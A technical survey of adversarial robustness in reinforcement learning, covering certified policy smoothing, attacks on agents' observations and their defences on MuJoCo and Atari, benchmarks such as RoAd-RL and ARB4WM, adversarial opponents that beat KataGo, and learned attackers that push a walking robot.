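The whole-episode argument has a gap. For an image, the attacker chooses δ before the classifier draws its noise, so δ shifts the noise cloud without changing its shape. An agent draws new noise at every step, and the attacker can learn about earlier noise from the agent's actions. For example, an attacker who sees the agent step left can infer which way the noise pushed the observation and choose the next perturbation accordingly. Because later perturbations can then depend on earlier noise, the noisy observations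 of the whole episode no longer form a shifted copy of the original cloud, and the proof for images doesn't apply.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap. They limit the attacker's total ℓ2 change over the episode to B and let the attacker spend it on whichever steps matter most. Their proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. It then works backwards from the end of the episode. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian cloud, and in the worst case only the length of the remaining perturbation matters, not its direction. An attacker could therefore spend the whole remaining budget one step sooner without losing any worst-case power. Repeating this moves the entire budget to the first step, where the attacker has no earlier noise to react to. The formula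 for images then applies:

$$P(\text{success under attack})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here p is the probability of success with noise and no attacker, and "success" can be any yes-or-no outcome. If the agent succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes and the attacker's budget B equals σ, the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 74%. It is 87% if B is half of σ, and 36% if B is twice σ.

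The result also covers the percentile bound in CROP, whose attacker can never exceed a total of ε√H. This result is much tighter than CROP's separate bound on the average return, which relies on a limit to how fast that average can change. If the return is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.95, and the attacker's total budget equals σ, CROP's bound on the average guarantees only 0.15.

Kumar and colleagues bound the average return by applying the formula to each possible threshold. Suppose an agent earns at least 100 points in 99% of noisy episodes and at least 200 in 95%, and B equals σ. Under attack, these shares are at least 91% and 74%, so the average return is at least 100 × 0.91 + 100 × 0.74, or 165 points.

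Policy smoothing draws only one noise sample per step, so it adds almost no computation when the agent acts. However, the evaluator has to run many episodes, 10,000 per task in these experiments. Because the method uses a single sample per step, its guarantee covers only the average over many episodes, and any one episode can still go badly.

### Results on games and control tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: pole balancing, driving an underpowered car up a hill, Freeway, and a short version of Pong that ends after one point. In pole balancing and short Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed return against every attacker was higher than the return undefended agents achieved against one practical attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than guaranteed, but this may only mean the attack was weak. An attack on a smoothed agent can target the average over the noise,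 while the agent acts on a single draw that the attacker can't predict.

In a full game of Pong, where the first player to score 21 points wins, the guarantee was useless. The formula allows for the worst case, an environment in which one early change ruins everything that follows, but the points in Pong are nearly independent of each other. An attacker who perturbs each of 25 points by the same amount needs five times the total budget required for one point. With a total of 5σ instead of σ, the guaranteed success rate for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack drops from 74% to 0.04%. A tighter formula would have to use facts about the game, because Kumar and colleagues constructed an environment in which the existing formula is exact.

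The budgets are also small for agents that see images. A Pong observation has 84 × 84 values, and changing every value by one brightness level for 100 steps adds up to an ℓ2 length of 3.3. With σ = 1, an agent that succeeds in 99.9% of noisy episodes would be guaranteed to succeed in only 42% of them under a perturbation of that size.

*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) aims to improve the ordinary performance and robustness of smoothed agents, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents for larger certified radii. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) considers risk-sensitive returns instead of average ones, giving more weight to bad episodes. It also describes an extension of return certificates to attackers with an ℓ1 budget and to attackers who may change only a limited number of values.

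## Attacking what a reinforcement-learning agent observes

An observation attack changes what an agent sees without changing the environment. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in 2017. They ran the gradient-sign attack on Atari agents trained with three algorithms, and small perturbations cut the agents' scores heavily. That attack treats every frame as a separate image to misclassify. The strongest attacks since then choose each perturbation for its effect on the rest of the episode.

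### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave the problem its usual formal statement in 2020. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent's environment, with transition probabilities p, rewards R and a discount factor γ. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s, usually everything within an ℓ∞ budget ε. Each step then goes as follows:

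1. The environment is in state s, and the attacker picks an observation s_ν from B(s).
2. The agent picks an action a using its policy π and the altered observation s_ν.
3. The environment pays the reward and moves to the next state according to a and the true state s.

For a fixed policy, the lowest expected return that an attacker can force from each state satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{s_\nu\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_\nu)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

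This is the standard equation for finding a best policy, except that it minimises over observations instead of maximising over actions. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker sees the true state, its action is the altered observation, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the agent is part of its environment. In a small environment, an evaluator can solve the equation by applying it repeatedly, which gives the exact worst case. In a large one, the evaluator has to train an attacker, and the result is again only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

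Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 10 steps, and the attacker may alter one observation. An attacker who looks for the largest immediate loss makes the agent miss one point, and the return is 9. But at step 3 the path forks. A wrong turn there costs nothing at that step and forfeits the last seven rewards, so an attacker who plans ahead cuts the return to 3. The first attacker ignores the last term of the equation, the value of the next state. (With a limit on the number of alterations, the attacker's state must also record how many are left.)

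### Is there a best defence?

An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is not guaranteed when an attacker can alter the agent's observations. In their counterexample, some random policies beat every deterministic one, and no policy is best from every state, because doing better from one state means doing worse from another.

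Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reply that such cases are rare. They prove that if the attacker may only show observations with the same best action as the true state, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one, so robustness can be achieved without reducing return. They argue that in complex tasks this restriction excludes almost nothing.

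Their proof assumes a finite list of actions, as in Atari games. A robot that sets continuous forces usually needs a slightly different force in each state, so nearly any alteration would break the condition. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. It should take the narrow bridge when it can see clearly and the wide one in fog. On the narrow bridge, a small error in position can change which way to steer, so the condition rules out the errors that make the wide bridge the better choice.

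Zhang and colleagues also showed that the best attacker can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation causes. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while no policy's return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It has mainly been used to motivate a defence that penalises the agent during training for changing its action when the observation changes slightly.

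### From random noise to learned attackers

Evaluators use a ladder of attacks that take more and more account of the agent's future:

- Random noise picks any allowed perturbation.
- The maximal action difference attack (MAD) looks for the perturbation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most. It needs only the policy. The search has to start from a random point, because the difference is zero and has no slope at the unaltered observation. A large change in action may still do little harm.
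- Critic attacks run PGD against the critic, a network that many agents learn during training to estimate future return. They look ahead, but only as well as the critic does, and Zhang and colleagues found that the critic left over from training is often a poor guide.
- Robust Sarsa learns a new, more robust estimate of the fixed policy's future return and then attacks with that.
- SA-RL, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, as the equation suggests.
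- PA-AD, by Sun and colleagues (2022), divides the work. A learned attacker decides in which direction to push the agent's action, and a gradient step finds the perturbation that does so.

PA-AD's division helps when observations are large. In the simulated robot task Ant, an SA-RL attacker must choose 111 numbers at every step, while a PA-AD attacker chooses a direction in the 8-dimensional action space. Learning to set every pixel of an Atari screen directly is much harder still.

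An attacker may also alter only some frames. Lin and colleagues (2017) attacked a subset of time steps and used a generative model to plan how to lure the agent into a chosen state. The timing of an error can matter more than its size, as in the ten-step example.

### The same agents under weak and strong attacks

Nakanishi and colleagues ran eight attacks on agents in four MuJoCo tasks. They trained the agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, with and without defences. Robust-PPO adds the penalty on action changes, and they trained the two VALT agents with their own method. They trained each learned attacker once with PPO and once with SAC, and the table gives the lower of the two results. The attacker could change each observed number by up to 0.15 in HalfCheetah and Ant, and by up to 0.05 in Walker2d.

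| Task and agent | No attack | Random noise | MAD | PGD on critic | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | 3,821 | 3,447 | 4,448 | −128 | −65 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | 3,288 | 3,424 | 4,215 | −51 | 1,171 |
| HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS | 6,027 | 5,900 | 5,850 | 4,647 | 5,834 | 5,216 | 5,396 |
| Walker2d, Robust-PPO | 4,323 | 4,320 | 4,305 | 4,162 | 4,097 | 293 | 281 |
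| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | 996 | −27 | −23 | −106 | −1,953 | −1,047 |
| Ant, VALT-SOFT | 6,719 | 6,552 | 5,287 | 2,757 | 3,088 | 3,808 | 3,684 |

Random noise reduces the HalfCheetah PPO agent's return by 4%, while the learned attackers eliminate it entirely. Robust-PPO on Walker2d would look almost invulnerable if testing stopped at the Robust Sarsa attack.

Training the attackers only with PPO would make Robust-PPO look far more robust than it is. The PPO-trained SA-RL attacker left it with a return of 4,101, and the SAC-trained one left it with 293. The task, agent and budget were the same, so the PPO-trained attacker had failed to learn a good attack.

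The ranking of attacks by strength also varies. On the defended Ant agent, plain PGD on the critic did more damage than any learned attacker. Nakanishi and colleagues found SAC agents generally more sensitive to this attack, because SAC trains a critic to estimate the long-term return of each action, and an attacker needs that information. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks and report the lowest average return.

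### Defended agents on MuJoCo

The next table compares undefended PPO with four defences. SA-PPO uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty on action changes. CAR-PPO, from Li and colleagues' paper on optimal robustness, concentrates training on the worst perturbed samples in each batch. BAR-PPO comes from *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any attack tested.

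| Task (budget) | PPO | SA-PPO | CAR-PPO | BAR-PPO | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,711 / 1,652 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,029 / 3,099 | 5,024 / 2,825 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

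The first four columns come from one research group, which used the same six attacks throughout and reported the median of 17 trained agents. The VALT-SOFT column uses Nakanishi and colleagues' attacks and a different base algorithm, so small differences between it and the other columns are not meaningful.

The BAR-PPO paper, from December 2025, says that the method significantly surpasses all baselines in the worst case. Its comparison leaves out CAR-PPO, which some of the same researchers had published in February with higher worst-case returns than BAR-PPO's on all four tasks.

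CAR-PPO's scores should also be read with caution because they depend on a setting that controls how strongly training concentrates on the worst samples. The headline worst-case return on Walker2d, 4,303, came from the best of three values of this setting. The other two gave 1,098 and 1,362. If the researchers chose the setting using scores under the same attacks, the headline result overstates what a developer would get on a new task.

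Part of the apparent robustness can also come from the base algorithm. In Nakanishi and colleagues' worst case, an undefended SAC agent earned 2,979 on Hopper, far more than any of the PPO-based defences in the table, but undefended SAC collapsed on HalfCheetah and Ant. They cite earlier theory linking SAC's encouragement of varied actions to robustness, though that theory concerns changes in dynamics and rewards.

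### What robustness costs without an attack

Training directly against the strongest attacker can greatly reduce an agent's return when there is no attack. Li, Lv and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary PPO, it lowered this return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. The trained Ant agent earned 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 in the worst case, a drop of about 4%. This is the smallest relative drop of any Ant agent in their paper, yet SA-PPO earns more both with and without an attack. An agent that stood still could have no drop at all, so any relative figure has to be reported with the absolute return.

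Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the loss to the training process. The best policy may be the same with and without an attacker, but a worst-case objective lowers the value of every fragile policy, including those that training would have to pass through to reach a good one. Training then gets stuck at policies that are robust but perform poorly. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of the starting policies. BAR-PPO instead combines ordinary training with training against a weaker attacker that maximises the change in the agent's action probabilities.

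Without an attack, how much return the newer methods lose depends on the task. Compared with undefended PPO, CAR-PPO's return is about 7% lower on Ant and no lower on the other three tasks. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS's return is 45% lower than undefended SAC's. But random noise within the same budget reduces the undefended agent's return by 42%, so anyone with imperfect sensors may lose little by choosing the defended agent.

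Robust training can also require more environment steps. Methods that alternate between training the agent and training an attacker used about twice as many, 20 million instead of 10 million on Ant. VALT avoids this by using the agent's own critic to work out what the attacker would do.

### Defended agents on Atari

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained agents for four Atari games with a perturbation budget of 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel, and attacked them with 10-step PGD at budgets of up to 5/255. The undefended agent is DQN, and their defended agent is the version of CAR-DQN that trains with interval bounds.

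| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, 3/255 | CAR-DQN, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

Changing pixels by one brightness level cuts the undefended agents' scores to almost nothing but doesn't lower the defended agents' scores. In Pong, early adversarial training scored only −5 under attack, while several defences now keep a perfect score against a change of this size. On RoadRunner, with a change of three brightness levels (3/255), RadialRL scores 42,162 points, more than CAR-DQN.

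The attacks in these tests are relatively weak. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD and MinBest, which both aim to make the agent's preferred action less likely at each frame and don't plan ahead. They didn't run PA-AD or any other learned attacker on the Atari agents, although PA-AD was designed for images. Even the two simple attacks gave different results in Pong, where RadialRL's agent scored 21.0 under PGD and 4.9 under MinBest at 5/255.

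For perturbations of size 1/255, Li, Zhang and colleagues also computed the share of frames on which bounds guarantee that the agent's preferred action can't change, which is better evidence of robustness than the attacks provide. The share was 98.6% for CAR-DQN in Pong and 76% in RoadRunner, where RadialRL reached 99.4%. A version of CAR-DQN trained with PGD instead of bounds still scored 43,286 points in RoadRunner under attack, but its guaranteed share was zero, so the results of the two attacks are the only evidence that it is robust.

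These scores are weak evidence of robustness to perturbations outside the budget. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, Korkmaz (2023) found that Atari agents trained with SA-DQN and RadialRL were still vulnerable to perturbations along directions that don't depend on the agent's policy. An attacker could use such directions without computing a new perturbation for each agent. Similarly, training image classifiers against one set of perturbations often left them vulnerable to others.

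### RoAd-RL

Mohan and colleagues built RoAd-RL to give researchers common code for such tests. Their benchmark uses six agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC on a moon-landing game and a motorway simulation. They count 192 configurations of agents, attacks and defences, each run for 600 episodes. The count of 192 assumes eight defence settings, but their results cover seven, including no defence. The score is the average return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return of the undefended agent without an attack.

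Some defences did more harm than the attacks. The SAC agent in the motorway simulation scored 1.00 with no defence, and no attack affected it. Adding a detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones reduced its score to between 0.15 and 0.17. In the moon-landing game, the DQN agent scored 0.79 under the gradient-sign attack, and adding the same detector lowered its score to −2.02. These results don't depend on how strong the attacks were, because a defence is no use if it sharply lowers the score of an agent that no attack has affected.

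The positive results are much weaker. Mohan and colleagues recommend temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations. It raised the moon-landing SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75, but cut the motorway SAC agent's score from 1.00 to about 0.54. More importantly, the attacks don't account for the defence. RoAd-RL's attack code computes a perturbation against the undefended policy and only then passes the result through the defence. An adaptive attacker would differentiate through the average and push three successive observations in the same direction. The gain from smoothing may therefore come from testing the defended agent with an attack designed for the undefended one.

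The attacks themselves are also weak. RoAd-RL has the gradient-sign attack, a 10-step PGD and an attack that changes only a few of the observed numbers, and none of them takes later time steps into account. On the moon-landing DQN agent, the one-step gradient-sign attack did more damage than PGD (0.79 compared with 0.85), so PGD wasn't finding the worst case. For an image classifier, this result would suggest a faulty PGD, but for an agent it may only mean that a larger error at each time step doesn't lead to a lower return.

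Two of the six agents add little information. The moon-landing PPO agent was so poor to begin with that most attacks and several defences improved it. The motorway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in every test, as it would if it ignored its observations.

### ARB4WM and agents with a world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change, and keep an internal state that they update with every frame. An altered frame can corrupt that state and so affect later decisions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents, all variants of Dreamer, on ten robot-arm tasks and ten other control tasks, with only camera images as input.

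The attacker can maximise any of five losses: the change in the agent's action probabilities, the randomness of its actions, the fall in its estimate of future return, the shift in its internal state, or the disagreement between the state it predicted and the state it infers from the new image. Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the estimated return was the strongest attack in 32 cases and increasing randomness in 28. Changing the action probabilities, the usual choice, was strongest in only 12. The last two losses, which attack the world model, were strongest in 4 cases each. Evaluating with any one of these losses alone would have overstated robustness in most cases.

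The benchmark also varies which frames the attacker may alter. These are the scores of the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, on four tasks under the attack that lowers its estimated return. The maximum score is 1.

| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.68 |
| Second half | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.94 |

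Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to errors that persist in the agent's memory. They may be right, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because an early attack can also leave the robot in a bad position when the second half begins. The results for attacks on every fourth and sixth frame don't show that rare attacks are harmless, because the schedule was fixed in advance and a real attacker could wait until an attack would do the most harm.

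Unlike RoAd-RL, ARB4WM tests defences with attacks that take them into account, using BPDA and averaged gradients. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored them, and less when the attacker accounted for them. Added noise gave little benefit to begin with, which is the main reason it lost little under adaptive attack. The filters helped least on a pole-balancing task, perhaps because they blur the thin pole that the agent has to track.

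ARB4WM's budgets go up to at least 0.12, which is about 31 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The Atari tests use only one to five levels, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. ARB4WM also has no learned attacker. Each of its five losses measures or estimates damage at the current frame, so the scores could fall further under an attacker trained to minimise the actual return.

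### Why agents have no AutoAttack

Mohan and colleagues write that reinforcement learning lacks a widely adopted robustness benchmark, and that most studies use their own code, budgets and measures. For example, papers report very different results for WocaR-PPO, a defence that estimates the agent's worst-case return during training. On Ant, with a budget of 0.15, its worst-case return was 1,830 in Li and colleagues' papers and −637 in Nakanishi and colleagues'. On Walker2d, Li and colleagues reported the lower return, 1,064 compared with 3,791. The teams trained their own agents and also used different attackers, so a reader can't tell which difference caused the gap.

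Shared code would help, but attacks on agents are also inherently harder to standardize than attacks on classifiers. AutoAttack runs the same fixed procedure on any classifier and needs only gradients and outputs. The strongest attacks on agents have to be trained from scratch for each agent, and this training can fail without warning, as it did for the PPO-trained attacker on Walker2d. Designers of a standard set of attacks would have to fix the learning algorithm, its settings, the number of environment steps and the number of restarts, and show that these choices work for agents they have never seen.

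AutoAttack is also stronger because it counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. An evaluator can't do the same for an agent by taking the lowest return over several attacks in each episode, because returns vary by chance and the lowest of several would be too low even if no attack had any effect. Averaging each attack's returns over episodes and then taking the lowest average is valid, but it loses the benefit of using different attacks for different starting positions.

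Two runs of the same training code can also produce agents of very different quality, which is why Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method. A full comparison would require training separate attackers against each of these agents, which multiplies the computation needed.

One way forward is to automate the search for a good attack. WMAttack, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, searches over attack types, step counts, restarts and schedules for world-model agents within a fixed computing budget, and it found stronger attacks than people had picked by hand. For now, a careful evaluation of an agent has to include at least a critic attack and learned attackers trained with more than one algorithm, all adapted to any defence that processes the observations.

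## Attacking an agent through opponents, physics and actions

An attacker who can't alter an agent's sensor readings may still be able to play against it, push it, interfere with its motors or rearrange its surroundings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for attacks on agents: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Attacks on rewards matter mainly during training. To test a finished agent without touching its observations, the evaluator freezes its policy π and gives the attacker some other influence u on what happens next:

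$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,u_t),\qquad u_t\in U(s_t)$$

Here u can be an opponent's move, a force in newtons, an error added to the agent's action or a change in friction, and U(s) is the set the attacker may choose from. As with observation attacks, the evaluator can train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The evaluator must also specify how often u may change. An attacker that sets the friction once per episode is much weaker than one that can lower it whenever the robot puts its weight on one foot.

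### Opponents trained against one agent

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test in contests between simulated robots. The victims had trained by self-play against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million and saw only the victims' actions. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

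The attacker won by putting its body in positions that made the runner fall over. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough. Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%, but a new attacker then won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner.

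A trained opponent gives a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would win against the agent than against perfect play. Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, so an evaluator who tried only that opponent would find no weakness.

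### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots weren't especially good at their games, which might be why they were fragile. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a tree search to look ahead. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

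The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or compute gradients through it. Their training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

1. The attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games.
2. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to later versions, then to more search, as the attacker started winning.

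Training the first attacker took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A commenter on *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a forum post about the result, objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people normally use. Wang and colleagues later barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 test games against this version. They then trained a second attacker against it. The commenter's objection is fair for the first attack but doesn't apply to the second.

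In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

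These are the attacker's results against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72% win rate comes from 36 wins in 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable for an attacker that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

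People can use the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. The human players adapted it to new opponents far better than the trained attacker did, which won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against.

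### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the patched network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

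Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was nine rounds of iterated adversarial training, which alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case convolutions caused the weakness. The table gives results for attackers trained against each defence. The compute column compares the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train its victim.

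| Defended program | Visits | Attack | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new attacker | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, final attacker | 26% | 42% |
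| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 467% | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. All the other attacks capture rings, whose shapes differ in ways that human players find trivial.

The compute column overstates the compute needed to break the May 2024 version. Its attacker used 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those had gone into the 2023 attacker that it started from. Adapting that attacker to a further year of defensive training took only about 290 GPU-days. The 467% for the vision transformer is misleading for the same reason. The program had trained for just 563 GPU-days, and adapting the original attacker to it took about 410.

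Iterated training did help. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the finished program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But three intermediate programs had also seemed robust because their attackers got stuck during training, and the final attacker beat all three. The defence may also have weakened the program's ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended KataGo from 2022 won 66% of games against the program produced by the nine rounds.

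The vision transformer result rules out convolutions as a necessary cause of the weakness, though it covers only one network of modest size. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result, in which a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers lowered the cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, that attacker had trained against KataGo, and the paper leaves new attackers to future work. KataGo's own patch also stopped the old attacker, but a retrained one then beat it.

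KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, gave a plausible explanation for why patching the flaws an attacker finds does so little to fix the others. Cyclic groups are rare in self-play, and they vary in size, in the stones inside them and in how they connect, so the number of distinct situations is enormous. The network doesn't generalize well enough from other fights on the board to handle them all. Each attacker finds one or two of the many remaining flaws and then stops searching.

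### Objections to the Go results

The attackers could query KataGo's network without limit, and the network never changed in response. Attacking a closed program that its owner updates often would be harder. But people have repeated the attack without access to the victims' networks, and an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

The first cyclic attacker also took a lot of compute to train, 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, and Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%. Retraining it against the patched KataGo took more compute per point of win rate than the original attack had. Wang and colleagues think much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. That would help protect against new attacks, but once someone has found an attack, a good player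 can learn it from a few game records.

For agents, compute partly replaces the perturbation budget used for images. An opponent may make any legal move, and a program as complex as KataGo must lose to some opponent, so the useful measure is how hard that opponent is to find. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring the least training compute an opponent needs to beat the agent at a given rate while using no more search than the agent does. Experiments can only give an upper bound on this number, because a better training method might need less compute. An attacker with the weights can win half its games without any training by playing a copy of the agent.

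They also propose two more measures. The first is whether a person of ordinary skill would consistently do better than the agent if they took over at moments picked by an all-knowing observer. KataGo fails this test, since amateurs can defend against all of these attacks. The second is how quickly the agent's results improve when it searches more.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. All the programs in these studies learned in much the same way, and methods that train against a varied population of opponents might leave fewer gaps. Some defence might also still work, even though the three tested failed. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so faster ways of finding attacks could change the outcome.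 The Go studies do establish that an agent's average strength is a poor guide to its worst case, and that beating a known attacker is weak evidence that it would beat the next one.

### Pushing a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first was a simple controller with no view of the terrain. In simulation, they ran four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, and the robot didn't fall in 1,000 trials. A learned attacker with the same force limit made it fall every time. The 1,000 trials show with 95% confidence that random pushes cause falls less than 0.3% of the time, but that bound doesn't apply to well-timed pushes.

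The second controller had made it through a real underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attacker could change the walking commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the weakness.

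Shi and colleagues reproduced the failures on the real robot using false commands and orientation errors, but they had no way to apply the simulated forces accurately. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance on flat ground when the orientation error could reach 3 degrees and stayed up when the limit was 2 degrees. They measured real errors of almost 3 degrees during normal indoor walking and conclude that the risk of such failures in use is "non-negligible". The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because errors in normal use aren't deliberately timed to the robot's steps or combined with hostile commands.

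The attacker's reward mattered a great deal. Evaluators often reward the attacker with the negative of the agent's own reward, but an attacker trained this way never made the robot fall. The robot's reward depended mostly on walking well. Suppose the robot loses one point for every clumsy step and a fall only ends the episode. The attacker then gains more from 500 clumsy steps than from a fall. Shi and colleagues instead penalised the attacker for every moment the robot stayed up, and gave it smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the joints. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, also uses a separate attack reward, because attackers trained on the negated reward can stay weak.

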